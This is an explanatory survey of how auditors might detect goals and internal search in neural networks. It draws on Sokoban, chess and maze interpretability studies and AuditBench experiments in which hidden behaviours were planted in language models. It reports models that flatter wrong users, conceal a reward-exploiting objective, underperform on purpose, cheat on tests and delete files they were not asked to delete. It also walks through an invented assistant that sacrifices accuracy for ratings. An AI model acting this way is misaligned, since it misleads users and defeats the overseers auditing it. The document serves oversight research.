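Another approach is to look for an objective that an auditor can replace. NicholasKees and janus expect a general-purpose search to keep its target separate from the rest of its machinery, because it has to work with many targets. Even a system with a single final goal may need this separation, since its subproblems have their own targets. If an auditor has found the target of a search, replacing it should make the system pursue the new target about as competently as the old one, rather than merely change the outcome.

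*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) doesn't require search. It places systems on a continuum from simple physical systems to organisms and AI models, and proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". A thermostat's dial stores such information, but a ball in a valley has no component that does, because only the shape of the ground determines where it comes to rest. This approach could include the guided missile, which the original definition leaves out. The lander would be a difficult case, because its preference for red exists only as a pattern in its rules.

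Rajcic and Søgaard extend their objection about formal models to definitions based on a system's internal workings. The objection is a fair warning about neural networks, because nobody knows beforehand which activations belong together. It is weaker for the minimax program, because anyone can point to the lines of code that contain the scores.

### What an auditor would have to find

NicholasKees and janus point out that information in a transformer's forward pass moves only from one layer to the next, so the number of layers limits how many steps a search can take. If the search needs the same evaluation several times in a row, the network has to learn it separately in several layers. A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid this limit, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input. Auditors might then find part of its search in the text.

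Probes alone can't establish that a search exists. Researchers have trained probes to read concepts such as "king safety" from AlphaZero's activations, but NicholasKees and janus note that such a probe may be detecting something related, such as the number of pieces on the board. Interventions give better evidence, but changing one concept may disturb others. A negative result is weak evidence against search, because the network may store its candidates in a form that the test can't detect.

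To show that a network meets the definition, an auditor would need evidence for each of its parts:

1. **Candidates.** The activations represent several possible actions or plans for the same situation, including some that the network goes on to reject. It isn't enough to find the action that the network takes, since a lookup table also produces one. The candidates may be partial plans, or constraints such as threats.
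2. **Objective.** Some component determines which results count as good, and it does so in many different situations. If the auditor replaces its content, the network competently pursues something else. For an inner alignment audit, the objective should also concern results outside the computation, such as a position on a board or the contents of a file, and not just the error of a prediction.
3. **Evaluation.** The network gives each candidate a value that depends on both its predicted result and the objective. If the auditor changes the predicted result of a chess move from a win to a loss, its value falls. If they also change the objective so that losing is good, its value rises.
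4. **Selection.** The values affect what the network does. If the auditor raises the value of a rejected candidate above all the others, the network chooses it, while changes of similar size to unrelated activations don't have this effect.

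## What researchers have found inside trained networks

The best evidence that a network can learn to search comes from networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The game is hard to play well without planning ahead, because the character can't pull boxes, and one careless push can trap a box in a corner and make the level unsolvable.

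Researchers have concentrated on one kind of network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three layers, each with 32 channels, which are grids of numbers that match the layout of the board. The network updates all three layers three times before every move. It has no built-in simulator or search procedure and learned by reinforcement learning, from a reward for solving levels. Yet it solves more levels when it gets extra time to compute before its first move. That looks like planning, but moves alone aren't enough to prove it, as the two tic-tac-toe programs showed.

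### Routes decoded from a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of activations, to look for plans inside a DRC network. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the character would step onto the square, and from which side. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe received only the 32 activations that one layer held for that square, so it had just 160 parameters and little capacity to compute a plan itself. Comparison probes that received the board instead of the activations did far worse.

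The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some levels, a short route appeared first, turned out to be blocked and was replaced by a longer one. When the experimenters made the character stand still for five steps, the decoded routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

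Researchers can also use a linear probe to intervene on the network. The probe's weights for an answer such as "never" form a list of 32 numbers, and adding this list to the activations at a square pushes the probe towards that answer. If the network uses the same information, its behaviour should change too. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They added the list for "never" along the short route and the list for a direction that led into the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. For the "random" columns, they used lists from untrained probes.

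| Layer | Character's route | Same, random | Box's route | Same, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random lists worked in roughly 30% of levels in most rows, and their success varied widely between lists, so the 56.2% in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The other results leave little doubt that the network forms plans and acts on them. The timing during training also supports this conclusion, because the network reliably benefited from extra time only once researchers could read its plans well with the probes.

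The study has weaker evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans. This evidence is mainly examples in which a bad route disappeared, and an observer can easily see evaluation in such examples even if there is none.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC network. They found that individual channels hold the plan, so researchers can read it without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the network will push a box on that square to the right. They call these path channels and counted 59 among the network's 96.

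The network connects its channels through kernels, small tables of weights that determine how the value at one square affects the values at neighbouring squares. By reading the kernels, Taufeeque and colleagues could describe how a route comes about:

1. **Starting.** Kernels that respond to the picture of the board put positive values next to boxes and targets.
2. **Extending.** In the "box right" channel, one kernel copies a positive value one square to the right, which extends a route forwards from a box. Another copies it one square to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. Weaker kernels turn corners, so routes run straight until something stops them.
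3. **Pruning.** Walls produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, which gives an alternative room to grow.
4. **Choosing.** If two directions compete at the same square, each lowers the other's value until only the stronger one is left.
5. **Moving.** A few further channels pick out the character's next step from the finished plan.

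Suppose a box stands four squares to the left of a target, with open floor between them. It must be pushed right from its own square and from each of the three squares before the target. In an idealised version, positive values initially appear on the first and last of these four squares. One update later, each has spread by one square and the route is complete. The kernels encode where each push takes a box, so they contain part of a model of the game.

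Several interventions support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by only 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random. To test the pruning, they made the negative values at blocked squares positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for the next few moves, where negative values also have other functions. When they cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

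They also used the account to fix a failure. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger boards its routes faded before they reached the target. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2, the network could solve a 40-by-40 level. They would have had no reason to try this if they had only found a pattern that correlates with planning.

### What the earlier probes had picked up

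Taufeeque and colleagues compared the path channels with linear probes of the kind that Bush and colleagues had used. They tried to make the character take a different action from the one it was about to take, by editing either the channels or the activations along the direction a probe had learned. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. For the character's own movements, the channels succeeded in 53.2% and the probe in only 20.7%. (The character's channels affect the next move only when it isn't pushing a box, which lowers both figures.)

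This is because the probes gave weight both to path channels and to channels that only correlate with them. Training rewards a probe for predicting correctly, even from activations the network doesn't use. Suppose channel A causes a push, and channel B always has the same value as A but affects nothing. A probe that weights the two equally predicts the push perfectly, but half of any edit along the probe's direction changes B, which has no effect.

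### Whether the Sokoban network has an objective

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimiser, with an internal planning process and a learned value function. A value function scores how good it is to take an action in a given situation. The values in the path channels resemble such a score, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network chooses the route with the higher value.

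The resemblance is incomplete because the path channels do not record a route's length. The training reward subtracted 0.1 points for every step, so a proper value function would give a longer route a lower score. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network usually chooses shorter routes only because they connect a box with its target sooner. They tested this on one level with two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When they wrote both routes into the network's starting state with two squares missing from each, the network chose the longer one. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one lacked two, it chose the short one.

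An auditor would infer from the network's behaviour that it prefers short solutions, but would find no penalty on length in its activations, because the preference comes from the speed at which routes grow. Barnett's hypothetical lander likewise steers towards red ground without storing that goal anywhere.

Three of the four parts of the search definition have good support here. The network represents alternative routes, strengthens or weakens them according to what lies along them, and acts on the strongest. The fourth part, the objective, is harder to establish. Some channels mark the target squares, but editing them to mark an empty square as a target would change the network's representation of the level, not its objective. Changing the objective would require altering the kernels that make targets attract boxes, so that corners, for example, attract them instead. If the network then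 filled corners as skilfully as it now fills targets, that would be strong evidence of a separate objective. Interventions so far have changed the network's routes and, in one case, how far it can plan, but not its objective.

The mechanism also does not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small and seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues did find similar channels and kernels in four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting parameters.

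### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the trained network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines the network with a search procedure written by its programmers. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move in a single forward pass. Without the search procedure, it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

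The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though nothing happens on h4 until White's next turn.

Jenner and colleagues tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered position, for instance with one piece removed, in which Leela preferred a different move but the weaker network's output hardly changed. They then ran Leela on the original position, overwriting the activations for one square with those from the altered position. In layer 10, overwriting the square of the player's second move reduced the log odds of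 the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

They also found a single number in layer 12 that controls how much information one part of the network passes from the square of the later move to the square of the first. The network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each position. Setting this one to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe predicted the player's next move after the first with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

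This is causal evidence that the network predicts consequences and uses the predictions, but Jenner and colleagues did not claim to have found search. They followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. Their puzzles were also unusually tactical, so the results may not generalise to quiet positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) has since reported evidence that the network does consider several lines, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

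### Winning moves that the network rejects

A search found inside a network may not determine what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tested which move Leela's chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer, by sending activations from the middle layers directly to the part that produces the move. In many puzzles, the middle layers favoured the correct move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the last layers replaced it with a safer one.

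Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The look-ahead worked much as it does in puzzles that the network solves. Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its training does not seem to have favoured the quiet moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that had generated Leela's training data, the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, was higher after the correct move than after the network's chosen move in 97.0% of the puzzles.

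The proposed explanation is that the network has a general preference for safety, which helps in most games but also influences its play in positions where safety is the wrong choice. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. With the same change, the network also solved about a third of a separate group of puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change may partly make it play more boldly in general instead of removing one specific override.

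An auditor who had found the look-ahead and used it to predict Leela's moves would have been wrong in all 8,648 positions. The step from evaluating moves to selecting one therefore needs its own test. It is also unclear whether to call the preference for safety a second objective that competes with winning or a habit with no objective behind it.

### Planned rhymes

Language models produce text one token at a time, but a model writing rhyming verse may need to select a line's last word before starting the line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an easier-to-interpret substitute for parts of the model. Their results suggest that the model can select a likely rhyming word in advance and choose the words before it to fit. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations are based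 on measured causal effects but apply only to the prompt studied, whereas an explanation based on the model's weights covers every input.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call the rhyme study qualitative. They propose much simpler ways to test for this kind of planning and try them on rhymes and question answering.

A planned rhyme, like a planned push in Sokoban, is evidence that the model represents something it has yet to do. It doesn't by itself show that the model compared one rhyme with another, let alone that it has any goal beyond the end of the line.

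### A map of the maze inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues used mazes to test a language model's behaviour and to try to read its beliefs and plans. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, was given each maze as a grid of symbols and chose one step at a time. Mirroring or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference to its results, so it was not relying on a habit such as "go right". When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

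The useless key also affected the model's choice of route. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The model reached the goal slightly less often than it did in the same mazes without the key (71.4% compared with 75.5%).

The probe that decoded the maze with about 70% accuracy was a small neural network. It used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had started to reason, and its predictions for all the squares together form a map. A linear probe reached only 39.1%, which suggests that the model does not store the maze in a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum of activations. The decoded maps usually included the true positions of the character and the goal, but they often marked several neighbouring squares as well and showed walls poorly. Even on 15-by-15 grids, though, the best guesses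 for the character and the goal were on average less than two squares off.

A probe's success shows less about the model when the probe can compute more for itself. The 160-parameter probes in Sokoban could hardly have worked out a route themselves. A neural-network probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units can compute more, so the gap between 70% and 39% leaves some doubt about how far the model itself had assembled a map.

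### Mistakes that fit a wrong map

A model that walks the wrong way may have a wrong belief about where the goal is. If the goal is straight ahead but the decoded map places it ahead and to the left, a step to the left is a mistake in the maze but a good move on the map. Arghal and colleagues found that 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. They conclude that inaccurate beliefs, not a lack of goal-directedness, account for a substantial share of the failures.

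That is a promising way to handle agents with false beliefs, such as Alice, but the figures don't yet show that it works. The real maze fits the model's moves better than the decoded map does, at 86.9% on average compared with 82.5%. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61.1% and 86.6%, depending on the maze's size, were right in the real maze. The simplest explanation for those moves is that the probe misread the model.

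Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the blur in the decoded maps, since they had reduced each map to a single best guess of where the character and the goal were. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real maze did. However, each extra candidate makes more moves count as optimal. With ten, almost any move can count, much as an objective chosen to fit can explain any behaviour.

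### Plans that fade after a few steps

Arghal and colleagues also trained decoders to predict the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. The best decoder predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% using those from before. The activations from before reasoning were more informative about longer sequences, but the decoder got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%.

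Random guessing would get five moves right about once in a thousand attempts, so these figures are well above chance. But a decoder could also beat chance by learning only which sequences are common, because a character that has just gone up in a maze will often go up again. The results suggest that the network roughly represents the next few steps, which is far less than the complete routes found in Sokoban.

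Reasoning also lowered the probe's accuracy at decoding the map, from 75% to 60%, with a marked loss of information about the goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing the maze towards choosing its next step. An auditor who recorded activations at only one point might therefore miss information present a moment earlier.

### When reading works and changing does not

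In 456 attempts, overwriting a single layer never changed the model's move, but overwriting all layers did. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues ran these tests on pairs of mazes in which the character or the goal stood in different places, so that no move was optimal in both.

In 144 control runs, where the right move was the same in both mazes, overwriting left the move unchanged, so the method does not simply break the model. But the success with all layers is only weak evidence about how the model uses its map, because replacing everything the model has computed about the grid, at every layer, amounts to showing it the other grid. Any model that reads its input would respond to that.

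Patching single layers may have failed for either of two reasons. The model may hold the same information in many layers, so that the rest compensate when one changes. Or the probes may have read something that the model never uses for its decision, like the spurious channels in Sokoban. Researchers could test this by overwriting growing groups of layers to see how many it takes to change the move. These patching experiments were preliminary and covered only 7-by-7 grids.

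Arghal and colleagues did not look for alternatives the model had rejected or for a component that scores outcomes. The prompt stated the goal, so even a perfect map that included the goal square would show only that the model had processed its instructions.

### Reading a task from a thousand sets of weights

Rajcic and Søgaard ran an experiment that seems to count against looking for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting artificial data points into two groups, but the points came from different distributions. They then used a classifier to predict, from a network's raw weights, which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and neither did a more flexible, non-linear one. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can serve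 the same goal.

Raw weights are hard to compare because networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, a network with two layers can multiply its input by 6 as 2 × 3, as 3 × 2 or as −1 × −6. A classifier that processes each weight separately finds no pattern common to the three networks. In larger networks, one can also reorder the units within a layer without changing the output, and ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

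Multiplying the two layers together reveals the 6 immediately, so the weights already contained it. Running the networks would be an even easier way to tell them apart, because two networks that sort points by different rules will give different answers on some points, and their activations on those points will differ too. The probes in the Sokoban, chess and maze studies all read activations. For that reason alone, the experiment provides little evidence about whether those probes can work.

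It is also a stretch to treat sorting points as a goal, for the same reason that an image classifier doesn't generally pursue one.

The experiment does support a narrower warning that a probe trained on one network may not work on another. Xu and Rivera's classifier, which recognised how a language model had been trained, worked across several models, but all were versions of LLaMA-2-7B and so started from the same weights. The Sokoban results give reason for some optimism about separately trained networks. Taufeeque and colleagues found corresponding channels in their four other networks by checking which future moves each channel predicts, rather than assuming that the same channel does the same job in every network.

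### What decoding a goal would take

Arghal and colleagues describe their probes in terms of *propositional interpretability*, an idea from the philosopher David Chalmers. The aim is to describe a system's inner states as attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Someone can have different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, they can believe that the box is on the target, expect it, plan to make it true or want it to be true.

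A probe identifies only the content of a representation. If it decodes "box on the upper-left square" from a network's activations, the network may be representing where the box is, where it will go or where it ought to end up. To find out which, an auditor has to see how that information behaves when other things change. For a maze, the differences would look roughly like this.

| The activations hold | Overwriting them should change | If a new wall blocks the route, they should |
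|---|---|---|
| A map | The plan, if the false map calls for a different one | Change to include the wall |
| A plan | The next moves, until the system plans again | Change to a new route |
| A goal | The plans in many different mazes, but not the map | Stay the same |

By this standard, the routes in the Sokoban network are plans, because they change when the board changes and editing them changes where the character goes. The grids decoded from GPT-OSS-20B have the content of a map, but they have not passed the test in the middle column. None of the studies has decoded anything that meets both conditions for a goal.

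A trained network may not always have a separate representation of its goal to decode. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity that tracks progress through a task without separately representing the goal. GPT-OSS-20B may do something similar, since a probe could estimate its distance from the goal to within about three steps. In such a system, an auditor would have to find out which changes in the world count as progress.

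Rajcic and Søgaard also object that part of a goal can lie outside the system. A mouse may have learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without anything in its head representing cheese. This is less of a problem for an audit than it sounds. "Yellow" would be a better description of the mouse's goal than "cheese", because it predicts what the mouse will do when it meets a yellow brick.

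The model's attraction to useless keys would make a good first test case. An auditor could search GPT-OSS-20B for activations that draw it towards squares with keys, and remove their effect. If the model then stopped walking towards useless keys but still fetched a key when a locked door blocked its way, the auditor would have separated its attraction to keys from its knowledge of what keys are for.

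## What an auditor can test and what a result shows

Suppose a company's AI assistant answers homeowners' questions about repairs, and users rate each answer from one to five stars. The company trained the model partly on these ratings and partly on experts' checks of the answers' accuracy, but now suspects that the assistant pursues high ratings instead of accuracy. For example, when a user says that a crack in a supporting wall is only cosmetic, the assistant agrees, although the crack is dangerous. The example and its figures are invented. Each step applies one of the definitions and shows what an auditor could conclude from it.

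### Where the system ends

The auditor first has to decide which parts of the assistant to test. The assistant contains a neural network with fixed weights, but it also writes out its reasoning before answering, keeps notes on earlier conversations and can search building regulations. Any of these could contain part of a goal. The definitions don't settle which parts to test. Flint's applies to any collection of parts the auditor chooses, and the results of Kenton and colleagues' causal definition depend on which variables the modeller includes.

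An auditor can draw the line in several places and compare the results. Here, simulated users state 200 mistaken beliefs that they want the assistant to confirm.

| What the auditor runs | Share of mistaken beliefs confirmed |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 40% |
| Network with written reasoning | 45% |
| Network with reasoning, notes and search | 75% |
| The same, without the notes about ratings | 46% |

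Most of the increase comes from the notes, one of which is "confident agreement gets five stars". Deleting that note may not be enough. To check, the auditor clears all the notes, lets the assistant hold a few hundred conversations and sees whether similar notes reappear. If they do, the network tends to write such notes, and the problem will return. The auditor can also give the original notes to a different network. If that network also starts confirming mistaken beliefs, the notes work much like an instruction that many models would follow.

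Even one sentence of context can affect an audit's result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in language models by training them to play a fictitious model called PRISM-4. During the audits, each model's instructions included a sentence saying that it was PRISM-4. An auditor who ran the same weights without that sentence might have seen less of the behaviour.

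In the rest of the example, the auditor tests the behaviour of the whole product, because that is what homeowners use. To test internal workings, the auditor examines the network and treats the notes and written reasoning as part of its input.

### Which goal predicts the answers

Next, the auditor lists goals that could explain the answers. The assistant may aim to get high ratings, to be accurate, or to please users whether or not they leave a rating. It may also have no such goal, only a habit of agreeing with people who sound confident.

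To score these goals by maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the auditor needs variables that record the effects of an answer, such as its star rating and whether an expert would call it correct. Simulated users supply the ratings. If each question has two possible answers, and the better one always beats the worse one by the same margin, the score is

MEG = log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

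where p is the share of the assistant's answers that serve the goal. The auditor asks 1,000 questions. On 800 of them, the accurate answer also gets more stars. The other 200 are the mistaken beliefs, where it gets fewer.

| Questions | Answers that serve ratings | MEG for ratings | Answers that serve accuracy | MEG for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 without conflict | 95% | 0.49 | 95% | 0.49 |
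| 200 with conflict | 75% | 0.13 | 25% | 0.13 |
| All 1,000 | 91% | 0.39 | 81% | 0.21 |

The questions on which the two goals don't conflict cannot distinguish between them, just as ordinary CoinRun levels could not show whether an agent was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level. The questions on which the goals do conflict also produce a tie, because MEG gives a system the same score for working against a goal as for working towards it, so the auditor has to report the direction as well as the score.

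From this result, the auditor can say that "high ratings" predicts the answers better than "accuracy" does on this mix of questions. A habit of agreeing would predict the answers equally well. A low score for ratings would not have ruled out that the assistant pursues them. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the score can depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. For example, if the assistant only tries to avoid one-star ratings, a variable that records only whether a rating is five stars might not reveal this.

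The assistant may also have answered wrongly because it didn't know the answers. To check, the auditor asks the 200 questions again without mentioning what the user believes. The assistant now answers 94% of them correctly, so it knew most of the answers. On the performance measure of Everitt and colleagues, with random choice at 50%, its score for accuracy on these questions is (25 − 50)/(94 − 50), or −0.57. A model that merely made little effort to be accurate would score close to zero.

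Outside a test, investigators often can't repeat the question. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files it was not asked to delete. The agent may be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The study's automatic classifier is instructed to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, which reduces false accusations but will also miss some real cases. The study predicts that ordinary error will become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models improve.

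### Breaking the link between agreement and stars

The auditor distinguishes a goal from a habit by changing the consequences of the assistant's answers. This frozen-weights test follows the causal definition. A user who is wrong but rewards disagreement would be a poor choice for the test, because an assistant would disagree with that user whether it sought high ratings or accuracy.

| Situation described to the assistant | If it seeks ratings | If it seeks accuracy | If it has a habit of agreeing | Invented result |
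|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is wrong and rewards agreement | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees in 75% of cases |
| The user is right and rewards disagreement | Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees in 35% |
| The user is wrong and gives five stars whatever the answer | Has no preference | Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees in 15% |

In the second situation, the assistant usually disputes something true, which neither a goal of accuracy nor a habit of agreeing would explain. In the third, where the rating is certain, it usually gives the accurate answer. The assistant seems to pursue accuracy too, but to give it up when its rating is at stake. The suspicion that it pursues ratings instead of accuracy was therefore too simple.

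The second result still has a problem, because the assistant may read "this user rewards disagreement" as a request to disagree. The auditor can leave the sentence out and let the assistant learn the user's taste from the ratings. The auditor can also run a version that tells the assistant that the user enjoys disagreement but that nobody records ratings. If the assistant still disputes true statements, it is trying to please the user rather than to get high ratings.

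If the assistant had kept agreeing in the second situation, it might not have believed the description, or might not have worked out how to act on it. If it then disagreed when the auditor instructed it to get the highest possible rating, those explanations would be less likely, and the case for a ratings goal would be weaker.

After a positive result, it is still possible that the assistant seeks high ratings only as a means to another goal. For example, its goal might be to remain in use, and it might seek high ratings because the company replaces models with low ones. The auditor could test this by telling the assistant that ratings no longer affect any decision about the model. If it then stopped giving up accuracy for higher ratings, they were probably only a means.

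### Looking for the expected rating

So far the auditor has needed no access to the network's activations, but testing for search as Hubinger and colleagues define it requires that access. If the assistant meets their definition, its activations should contain an estimate of how many stars each answer would get, including the answer it doesn't give.

The auditor trains a probe to predict from the activations which of two possible answers the simulated user would rate higher, and it is right 85% of the time. The wording of a question may reveal what the user wants to hear, so the auditor compares the probe with a classifier given only the text, which is right 62% of the time. The auditor also tries activations from before and after the written reasoning, because Arghal and colleagues found that reasoning changed what their probes could decode.

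The network therefore seems to represent how users will receive each answer. An honest adviser would know this too, just as a good doctor can tell which diagnosis a patient hopes for. If the probe had failed, the network might still have contained such an estimate, or the assistant might have been following rules of thumb, like the simulated lander.

### Changing the expected rating

The auditor then edits the activations on the 200 conflict questions to swap the expected ratings of the two answers, so that the accurate answer appears to be the popular one. The assistant changes its answer in 62% of cases, compared with 9% for random edits of the same size.

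Before drawing a conclusion, the auditor checks whether the edit also changed what the network represents as true. If it did, the assistant may have switched to the accurate answer because the network now represented that answer as true, rather than because it predicted a higher star rating. If what the network represents as true stayed the same, the predicted rating is one of the causes of the assistant's choice.

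This still doesn't identify the objective. To do that, the auditor would have to locate whatever makes a high rating count as *good*, and change it. If they made low ratings count as good, the assistant should start to annoy users skilfully, even on subjects not used in the audit. If its behaviour didn't change, the network might have no separate objective, but the behavioural results would still be valid.

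The auditor could now report that, in simulated conversations about repairs, the assistant chose answers partly for the rating it expected, even when it could have given the accurate one. They could add that its notes made this worse, but not that it searches through possible answers or that ratings are its final goal.

### Audits with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance what a real model's goals are, so it is hard to tell how often an audit of this kind gets the right answer. Researchers have therefore planted objectives in models and asked others to find them. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective without being told what it was. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues,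 in which investigators with only black-box access could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as necessary. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, deference to users who are wrong, and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour by training a model on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models.

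The investigator, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0%, its best result, with a tool that used another model to write varied text openings for the audited model to continue. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had made the model. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest.

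White-box tools raised the investigator's average success only from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, and slightly lowered it on the models with the stronger training against confession. They helped more in some cases. On one model, the investigator found a planted scepticism towards AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more readable features. With each of two tools that write prompts for the investigator, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

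The planted behaviour closest to the repair assistant's is deference to users who are wrong. The investigator found it in 17 of 64 runs when it could only talk to the model, and in 41 when it could also read summaries of longer conversations that a separate auditing program had held with the model. The summaries lowered its success with another behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, from 60 runs to 37, because the investigator relied on them too much and explored less for itself.

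The investigator sometimes had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder pointed to programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Summaries of another model explicitly described its growing enthusiasm, which the investigator mistook for flattery. The investigator also followed false leads because a tool meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to misbehaviour they hadn't engaged in.

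### Why planted objectives are a weaker test

An auditing method that finds planted objectives may fail to find one that arose by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they explicitly trained each behaviour into the model with a small amount of extra training. Earlier research found that such training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. A goal that developed over the whole of training could be spread much more widely across them.

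Planting a behaviour also leaves traces that have little to do with goals. The best tool worked especially well on models trained on documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool matches the format of that training. Another model had been trained to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. When the investigator had it write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This is a way to recover training data, but a model that had come to seek ratings without planting might have no such texts to reproduce.

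Planted behaviours also come with a description, so a judge can check an investigator's guesses against it. An auditor of an ordinary model has no such description. Many of the 14 behaviours, including the growing enthusiasm, need not involve a goal. An investigator who correctly identifies one has found a pattern, but would still have to change the effects of the model's actions to learn whether the model is pursuing a goal.

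These models may be harder to audit than ordinary ones in one respect, because the researchers trained them not to confess. But a capable model with its own goal might hide that goal better than any of them.

### What a positive result is worth

All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. An auditor needs to know both the success rate and this false-positive rate.

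Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of models pursue a goal of their own. A test detects 80% of these and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. Of 1,000 models, 50 have such a goal, and the test detects 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the remaining 950. The chance that a flagged model is really affected is

40 / (40 + 95) = 30%

A positive result raises the probability that a model is affected from 5% to 30%, which justifies further investigation but is not enough to declare the model misaligned. A negative result lowers the probability from 5% to about 1%, since 10 of the 865 models that test negative are affected.

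Changing one assumption at a time can make a large difference:

| Assumption | Affected, after a positive result | Affected, after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 30% | 1.2% |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 81% | 1.1% |
| Half of all models are affected | 89% | 18% |
| Detection falls to 22% | 10% | 4.4% |

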